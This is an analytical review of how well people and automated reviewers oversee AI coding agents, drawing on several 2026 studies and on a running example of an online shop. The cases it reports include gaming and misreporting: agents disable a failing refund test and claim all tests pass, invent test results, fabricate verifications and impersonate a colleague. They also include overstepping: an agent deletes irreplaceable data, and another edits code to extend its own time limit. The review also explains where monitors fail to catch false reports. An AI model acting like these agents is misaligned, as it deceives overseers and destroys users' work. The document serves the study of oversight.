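Most of the remaining reviews contained comments but no decision. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the total length of comments fell by 28%. Pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals.

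When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work, they found a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. The table shows a larger rise, but it pools everyone's reviews, and the busiest reviewers may make up more of the most experienced group.

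Yu and colleagues also looked at code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of people's work. By June, approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. This is decent evidence that reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. However, the comparison follows the group month by month rather than the same individuals, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods.

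However, the comparison with human code does not rule out the main rival explanation, that agents' code improved and deserved more approvals. Better agents would raise the approval rate for agents' code and leave the rate for human code unchanged, just as habituation to agents would. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

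Yu and colleagues still lean towards habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who were only adjusting their trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This isn't convincing, because a reviewer who reads every line of a better pull request will usually approve it more readily and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also concede that some reduction in effort may be rational.

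Yu and colleagues also make a stronger argument that better agents did not cause the rise in approvals. An update reaches everyone at about the same time, so if better agents were the cause, approvals should have risen with the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated the effects of date and experience separately. Experience raised the approval rate for 65% of them, while the effect of date was close to evenly split between positive and negative. But half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, and for any one person experience and date rise together, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Reviewers may also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, so the code they receive would improve as they gain experience.

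The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a pull request spends waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer backlogs and spent less time reading, but they can't confirm this from their data.

Even if lighter review is rational, it can leave the remaining false claims undetected for longer. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests contain a false claim about the work and reviewers catch half of them, leaving five. If agents improve so that only five contain one, and more relaxed reviewers catch 40%, three remain. That is fewer than before, but each is likely to go unnoticed for longer. Testing whether reviewers really are missing a larger share would require planting comparable faults early and late in their experience with agents.

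### When the prompt doesn't show the damage

Some failures of review have little to do with a tired or trusting reviewer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of these, an agent had caused confirmed harm, such as deleting someone's documents. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described a weakness without showing harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its labels.

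User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. A few involved both.

In the first group, the problem was review density, because nobody checked the action. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to fatigue, since users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but a report that a user switched off the prompts isn't enough to establish why. In the second group, even a fresh and suspicious reviewer might have approved the command. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the danger may be in the script, which the prompt doesn't display. Paying more attention to the prompt would not have helped unless the reviewer also opened the script.

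Besides human review, model errors were a factor in 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs the agent and limits its access were a factor in 218. Public reports also can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the sessions in which agents left the files intact.

In reports that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately and about 10% noticed later. Another 8% remained unaware of it, and security researchers reported those cases. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people rarely report damage that they haven't noticed. Users also couldn't rely on agents to warn them. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Many of those may have been honest errors, because an agent often can't see the full effect of its command. In another 11%, Zhong and colleagues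 judged that the agent had lied, for instance by inventing test results.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities needed to supervise them. People get more decisions and information from agents than they can properly assess, so they start to rely on shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose touch with it and then lose the skill to judge it. Finally, the training loop described earlier rewards agents for whatever tired people approve.

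The evidence becomes weaker with each step.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people who supervise agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated approvals reduce attention | Anthropic's experiment and developers' own accounts | Research on vigilance and on repeated alerts |
| Reviewers rely on shortcuts | A study of experienced developers using coding agents | Studies of chatbot users |
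| Supervisors lose awareness and skill | Mostly developers' own accounts | Industrial automation and studies of other AI use |
| Approvals from worn-down reviewers make agents harder to oversee | None yet | An inference from how developers train models on human feedback |

Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on the shortcuts experienced developers take. These developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, but the second would mislead a reviewer in the online shop, where the agent had switched off the test that mattered. Chatbot users make similar mistakes when they take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

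The claim about lost skill relies much more on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge, research on operators who have lost touch with an automated process, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay with a chatbot is rather different from checking an agent's work, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. Some programmers report feeling distant from the code they review. That could reflect lost skill, but it could equally come from not having written the code, which has always made code review difficult.

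Reviewing code also exercises some of the skills it requires. A plant operator who watches steady dials for months gets almost no practice at controlling the plant, but a programmer who carefully reads an agent's code changes still gets practice at reading code. Programmers are more like Bainbridge's operators when they approve prompts by reflex or read only the agent's summary. In that case, shallow review would lead to the loss of skill.

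Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, which may mean they have learned when to step in.

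Evidence from outside software is similarly mixed. American Banker reported a survey of 230 American bank professionals in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer. This shows bankers are worried, but the survey didn't measure how many errors their reviewers missed.

To test the long-term claim, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and regularly give them planted faults to find without an agent's help. They would also need a control group that kept doing the work by hand. If both groups found the planted faults equally well, but the reviewers who supervised agents missed similar faults in their daily reviews, the problem would be attention or trust rather than lost skill, and rest or a better-designed check might be enough to fix it.

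## Can automated review or fewer, better-chosen human checks make up for it?

Automated review seems to catch dangerous commands far better than tired people do, so a fall in human checks doesn't always weaken review. Automated review is a much poorer substitute for human checks when an agent gives a false report, because the best-documented automated reviewer never reads what the agent says. People may also get more out of fewer checks if they choose them well, though the evidence comes mostly from a simulation and some fieldwork. The main legal rules require that someone be able to oversee a system, but set no standard for how much that person must catch.

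### The case for the automated reviewer

Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment where testers stopped 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 (89%), and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from the reviewer's 89.0% to only 89.6%, so adding a layer of people clicking "approve" would add almost nothing. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands were hard for both.

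Anthropic also studied ordinary use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, defined as harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

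This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Automated review was still optional at the time, and people who chose it may have been more careful or had safer tasks. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including ten with serious harm, and the systems flagged those ten along with 150 harmless sessions in manual mode and 410 in automated mode. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated ones, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or how well the model's grades matched human judgement, and it was assessing its own product.

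An earlier test used real mistakes, and the reviewer did worse on it. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which agents working for its employees had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The test also left out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

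The reviewer works in two stages, and more than half of these misses came from the second, which is meant to interrupt users less. The first stage is a quick filter that missed only 6.6% of the overreach but would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage rechecks whatever the filter flagged. It cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A company willing to accept more interruptions could presumably catch more.

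Outside testing has found a much higher miss rate, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Automated reviewers have one big advantage over people because their developers can improve them quickly. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that had got past an automated reviewer. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before the changes and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

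### What the automated reviewer never reads

In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also strips out the results of actions, such as web page contents, because these could contain hostile instructions. The reviewer did worse at spotting overreach when Anthropic left this material in. The design makes good sense against harmful commands, because an agent gains nothing from being persuasive.

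But the same design keeps the reviewer from noticing a false report. In the online shop, it wouldn't have seen the edit that switched off the refund test, because agents can edit files inside the project without review. It also wouldn't have seen "1 skipped", because that was the result of an action, or the message that all tests pass. Its default rules cover releases to live systems, so it might have stepped in when the agent tried to publish the new version. Even then, it would have considered whether the developer had authorised a release, and she may well have done so.

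A developer who switches from permission prompts to automated review loses a human check on covert falsehoods of this kind and gets nothing in its place. The loss may be small, since she would probably have approved the edit without checking it when the prompt showed it to her. But the 89% figure is no reason for her to trust the agent's reports more than before.

Another automated reviewer could read the agent's reports. A language model can easily compare "all tests pass" with an output that includes "1 skipped". But the reviewer would have to read the agent's own words and could be persuaded by them, a risk that Anthropic's design avoids. It would also need an accurate record of the test output, and if a skilful agent had rewritten the refund test to pass, that record would contain no contradiction.

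### Mistakes that the agent and its reviewer share

In March, the automated reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging the actions of another. Models from the same developer learn from much of the same data by similar methods, so they may misjudge the same things. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions, both would miss about 3% if their errors were unrelated, but still 17% if they always made the same errors.

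Anthropic's results contain a hint of this problem. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that overreaches has often made much the same mistake. This falls well short of proof, because vague instructions can mislead people too, and the reviewer caught 83% of the overreach. To find out, someone would have to check whether reviewers built on different developers' models miss the same cases.

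Someone also has to check the reviewer. Users can notice a wrongful block and complain because it disrupts their work, but a wrongful approval looks the same as a correct one. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Then about one approved action in 5,900 is dangerous, which is so rare that someone auditing approved actions at random is likely to miss one when it comes up. Only about one block in six is justified, so the people who handle blocks may start to overrule them by habit.

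Real faults are rare, but a company can plant its own. It could mix a hundred commands known to be dangerous into ordinary work and measure within days what share of them review misses, as long as the planted commands resemble real ones. This also takes human effort, but much less than approving every action.

In March, Anthropic called automated review "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, when the company made automated review the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

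### Asking a tired reviewer less often

People might also catch more problems if they reviewed fewer requests. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending requests more often to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe, because each harmless request uses up attention the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many difficult cases. By these labels, 83 of them needed a person's approval or should never run. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

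r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each request until the 65th, after which the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
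|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse at every capacity. But making fewer requests improves safety only if the guard mostly leaves out harmless actions, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they review, while an action that nobody reviews always gets through. If the capacity is 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, then by Turan's formula about 52% of them get through when the reviewer sees all 125 actions, and about 59% get through when the guard picks 80 actions at random for review.

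In Turan's model, later requests can't affect earlier reviews. But real reviewers who expect hundreds of prompts may skim from the start, as Anthropic's testers may have done. If a lighter load made people read every request properly, cutting requests could help even when the guard chose badly. Nobody has tested this with people who supervise agents. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is assumed and calls for a human study to measure it.

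The safest shares in the table are also a poor guide to real work. They are high partly because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, a good guard could leave nearly all actions out of human review.

It is also hard to decide which actions a guard should pass on. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but any guard has to apply somebody's tolerance for risk.

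A guard that looks for risky actions would also tend to miss covert falsehoods, since reporting a test result is harmless in itself. To catch them, people would need to choose which claims to check by how much later work relies on them. The developer in the shop could have opened the test output once, just before the agent began the forty actions that depended on it.

### What a plan leaves out

Reviewing plans looks like a good use of limited human attention, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. However, the 39% doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans that users catch. Anthropic has tested its reviewers by planting dangerous commands, but it has published no similar test with plans.

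However carefully a reviewer reads a plan, they can't tell from it what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In the shop's case, the plan might have been to replace the library, run the tests, fix any failures and update the documentation. Nothing in it was false when the developer approved it. The agent switched off the refund test only after the test had failed, long after the developer had reviewed the plan.

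In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They studied it in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The scientists set a task, run the agent, and then examine its output and logs, rather than watching it continuously.

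One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the automatic scoring marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

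If the agent presented the number as a group average, that was probably a covert falsehood, since its own code showed that the number wasn't one. The expected plan was sound and the answer was close enough, so a reviewer who read the plan or scored the output would not have caught it. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

### Audits, live monitoring and limits set in advance

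Audits like this one are valuable but slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading for one trivial question. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to explain itself instead, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

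Live monitoring adds time pressure, so people need to know what to look for. The laboratory's lead researcher had a check for a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, and it relies on knowledge that a general-purpose reviewer might lack.

Even this check can miss errors. Python numbers the first item in a list zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look right. The team mostly examined finished runs, although Passi and Singh present the example as live monitoring, so it provides little evidence that anyone can keep up with an agent while it works.

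People can also prevent some failures by setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. If the agent in the shop had lacked permission to edit tests, it couldn't have switched one off, and nobody would have needed to notice the edit. Steering can work well for failures that people foresee. But Passi and Singh report that when experiments by Sakana AI's automated research system ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

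Detailed instructions also have drawbacks. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt, since a short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, but a detailed one could give away the solution and make the test meaningless. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Outside a benchmark, a user who has to spell out every step gains little from delegating the work.

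Passi and Singh conclude that companies shouldn't leave oversight to individual users. They recommend that developers make it easy to trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it, and that organisations using agents give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work. These recommendations are sensible, but the fieldwork consists of cases rather than measurements, so it can't show how many more falsehoods the changes would catch. The laboratory was also a favourable setting for catching errors, because its scientists were looking for failures and had already decided what a correct answer looked like. Most people use an agent because they don't have the answer.

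### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

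Article 14 also names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness alone is unlikely to do much, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students in advance had only a limited effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it has little control over how many cases a customer's reviewer has to handle each day.

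These requirements aren't in force yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products. Even then, most coding agents will probably remain outside Article 14, because writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use.

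Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that oversight must match a system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no minimum for the share of an agent's work that people must review or the share of problems they must catch. A developer who has a stop button and has been warned about automation bias could still read "all tests pass" and let the agent continue.

This weakness is common in rules on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Most research suggested that people couldn't reliably do what the policies expected of them. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse, because they give agencies false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

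Green was writing about decisions such as whether a judge should follow a risk score on releasing a defendant before trial. The judge sees one recommendation at a time, while someone supervising an agent may face hundreds of actions, so supervision is probably harder in that respect. But a developer can rerun a test or undo an edit, while a judge has no comparable way to check a prediction about one person.

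Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Permission prompts would probably not meet this requirement, because people approved most of the dangerous commands in the one large test of them. Nobody has yet produced comparable evidence for plan reviews.

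## How does an undetected falsehood grow while an agent keeps working?

An undetected falsehood does more harm as an agent keeps working because it persists through more actions and later work builds on it. Simple arithmetic suggests that the falsehoods people find hardest to spot account for most of the delay in detection, and that falsehoods can spread faster than weak checks remove them. Experiments support the idea that one error by an agent leads to others. In software, though, tests and other outside feedback often stop the damage.

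### How long a falsehood lasts

Suppose a person checks an agent's work once every k actions. Each check covers everything the agent has done so far and catches a given falsehood with chance d, the detection rate, regardless of what earlier checks missed. A falsehood that appears at a random point between two checks waits k/2 actions on average for the next one. Catching it takes 1/d checks on average, so it gets past 1/d − 1 of them, and each miss adds another k actions. The average detection delay is therefore

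k/2 + k(1/d − 1) = k(1/d − 1/2)

If the developer in the online shop checks once every ten actions and catches half of the falsehoods each time, a falsehood goes undetected for an average of 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15 actions.

| Actions between checks (k) | Detection rate (d) | Average delay in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.136 | about 69 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 150 |

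All of these numbers are illustrative. The two lowest detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, where testers stopped 13.6% of them overall and about 5% late in a session. These two rates are probably too high for permission prompts, because the formula assumes that each check covers all the earlier work, but a prompt shows only one command.

A reviewer who approves every action by habit, and would notice a falsehood one time in twenty, leaves it in place longer than one who reads the work carefully every twenty actions, even though the careful reviewer makes only a twentieth as many checks. But careful reading can't fully make up for long gaps between checks. Even with a perfect reviewer who checks once every hundred actions, a falsehood remains for an average of 50 actions before the next check.

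The distribution around that average also has a long tail. With a check every ten actions and a detection rate of 0.136, about 23% of falsehoods get past ten checks in a row and so last at least a hundred actions. At a detection rate of 0.5, only one in a thousand does.

The average number of undiscovered falsehoods in an agent's work at any one time is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the detection delay. Suppose the agent tells one covert falsehood per hundred actions. With a delay of 15 actions, its work contains 0.15 undiscovered falsehoods on average, and with a delay of 150 it contains 1.5. If a company's agents start telling falsehoods half as often but the detection delay doubles, the average stays the same.

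### When falsehoods spread faster than people remove them

So far each falsehood has stayed single, but later work often builds on one, as it did on the false test report in the shop. Suppose the number of false items grows by a share r with each action. Over the k actions between two checks, one false item becomes (1 + r)^k items. The next check removes each of them with chance d, so a share 1 − d remains on average. From one check to the next, the expected number of false items is therefore multiplied by

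(1 + r)^k × (1 − d)

If this product is below 1, reviewers remove false items faster than the agent adds them, and one falsehood leads to a limited amount of bad work on average. If it is above 1, the expected number of false items keeps growing for as long as the agent works, even if reviewers keep finding problems.

With r = 0.02 and a check every ten actions, false items grow by about 22% between checks. Multiplying this growth factor (1.22) by the share of false items that reviewers miss gives 0.61 at a detection rate of 0.5 and 1.05 at a rate of 0.136. To keep the spread bounded, reviewers would have to catch more than about 18% of false items at each check, or more than 86% if they checked only every hundred actions.

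The threshold makes little difference in short runs and matters most in the longest ones, which tend to get the fewest checks. At a product of 1.05, one false item becomes about 1.7 after a hundred actions and nearly 180 after a thousand.

The growth rate of 2% per action is a guess, and the actual rate must vary a lot with how much of the later work builds on the falsehood. The growth would also slow eventually, because a project has a limited amount of work to contaminate.

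Another assumption in the model is that a reviewer who finds one false item fixes only that item. A developer who discovered the skipped refund test would probably check the refund page too, which would slow the spread. But if she only turned the test back on, the documentation would still contain the falsehood.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar condition for groups of agents that read each other's messages. In their model, a false claim starts to spread when

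β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent in one round of messages, ρ measures how tightly the network links the agents, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a round. An agent counts as adopting the claim if its conclusion depends on the claim, even if the agent never repeats it.

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in four arrangements of agents and fitted the model to the results. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and those of δ from 0 to 0.025. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents relied on the claim. The agents almost never dropped a false claim after adopting it, so any correction would have had to come from outside the group.

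Repetition may make a false claim seem better supported. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's false claim can end up in the material other agents work from, where it serves as evidence. When those agents restate the claim, their agreement may be taken as a sign that it is true, although every copy comes from the same source.

### Hard-to-spot falsehoods cause most of the delay

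Some falsehoods are much easier to catch than others, and this greatly lengthens the average delay before detection. Suppose that at each check reviewers have a 0.9 chance of catching each falsehood in the easier half and a 0.05 chance of catching each one in the harder half. With a check every ten actions, the easy ones last about 6 actions on average and the hard ones 195, for an overall average of about 101. The hard half accounts for 97% of the total delay. The average detection rate for new falsehoods is 0.475, and if every falsehood had that rate, the average delay would be only 16 actions.

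Repeated checks also become less effective. The first check catches 47.5% of the falsehoods, but the second catches only about 13% of the rest, because nine in ten of those are hard to spot. A company that measured its detection rate by planting new faults could therefore greatly overestimate how much a second or third review would help.

An average detection rate can also hide falsehoods that are spreading. With the same growth of 2% per action, an average rate of 0.475 gives a product of 0.64, which looks safe. But for the half of falsehoods that are hard to detect, the product is 1.16, so they multiply while the easy ones die out.

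Where d is zero, more checks of the same kind won't find the falsehood. For example, the developer would need a different kind of check, such as trying to collect the same refund twice, to discover that the agent had rewritten the refund test so that it would pass.

The same falsehood can be easy or almost impossible to catch, depending on where people look, so a low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is good at hiding things.

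### Do agents' errors really compound?

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, describes the textbook picture of how they fail. If an agent has the same small chance of error at every step, and one error doesn't change the chance of another, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time.

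In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet by turn 15 even the best model in the first experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. To avoid counting old mistakes again as new ones, they counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models performed better with a long record of correct answers, but they too made more mistakes when the record contained errors.

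Sinha and colleagues planted the errors, so this is good evidence that earlier mistakes caused later ones. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the effect in those agents.

However, the reasoning models' immunity may not carry over to real projects. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while they reasoned, but an agent partway through a software project has to build on code it has already written. A reasoning model could therefore make no new mistakes and still carry an old one through all its later work.

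Telling models to recheck their work only partly helped. Some made fewer mistakes in the early turns, but rechecking took up so much text that they reached their context limit sooner. Others made new mistakes while rechecking.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. For the first two kinds of work, they had labels showing whether each step was right or wrong.

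| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

These figures contradict the textbook assumption that errors are independent, but they don't show how much one error causes the next. The comparison pools many agents and tasks, and a weak agent on a hard task will make many mistakes close together even if none leads to another.

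Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or resulted from an earlier one. The share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This fits the idea that earlier errors cause more of an agent's mistakes as a run goes on, although two of the judges agreed only moderately well about which mistakes were new.

The step labels may understate the problem in one respect. A step counts as wrong only if the evidence the agent had at the time was against it, so a sensible step that builds on an old mistake can count as correct. This may help explain why 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

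Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that errors can shrink as they pass between models. They had chains of two or three language models answer questions on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each later model revising the earlier answers. In the chains of three, a score for false or unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

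But this result has a serious weakness, because the published averages imply that the models always worked in the same order. The final score in the chains of three matches LLaMA-3-70B's overall average to six decimal places. GPT-5.3, which apparently always went first, had the worst average. The score may therefore have fallen because a model that does better on this measure wrote the last answer, rather than because revision removes errors.

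Still, errors need not always grow. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can amplify, weaken or correct an error it receives. They measured how individual agents respond to errors and used this to predict how errors would spread through six multi-agent workflows. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A company could in principle make similar measurements before connecting agents to each other, instead of guessing at r.

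### Don't growing falsehoods give themselves away?

A falsehood that spreads has more chances to break something, and a crash, a failed test or a customer complaint can expose it even if no one is reviewing the agent. Spreading also gives a reviewer more chances to catch it. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching each false item, and those chances are independent, the reviewer will catch at least one of ten 77% of the time. Finding one may then lead to the rest.

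Such exposure makes thin review less harmful. Suppose that, without any review, a falsehood is exposed after 50 actions on average, with the same chance at every action. If reviewers catch half of the falsehoods at each check, the average delay before discovery is about 12 actions with a check every ten actions and about 38 with a check every hundred. Making checks ten times rarer therefore roughly triples the delay, whereas it would multiply the delay by ten if only review could expose falsehoods.

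The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied suggest that this often happens in software. The agents that repaired software overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed mistakes that the agents' reasoning had missed. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to poorer feedback, though the terminal tasks may also have been harder. They call these comparisons directional because they rest on smaller samples, and parts of their preprint are unfinished.

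Failing tests are a much weaker defence when the falsehood is about the tests themselves, as it was in the shop. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, which had no automatic check to expose the fake.

An agent can also pass its tests while causing damage they don't cover. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the data would be lost even if someone later discovered the deletion.

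Reviewers may not get an independent chance to catch each false item, either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse an early mistake as if it were correct and produce work that is internally consistent but wrong. When something doesn't fit, they tend to fix only that inconsistency instead of rechecking their assumptions. If the shop's refund page, documentation and release notes all repeat the same falsehood, a reviewer who compares them will find no contradiction.

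Even a plain contradiction helps only if someone acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 25 of them, the first fault was a fabrication, such as an agent's claim to have verified something it had never checked. These fabrications are close to covert falsehoods. In most runs, the first fault appeared early, typically about a fifth of the way through, long before the visible failure.

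In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

The paper also describes a run in a simulated software company, in which an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mix-up appeared on its screen twice.

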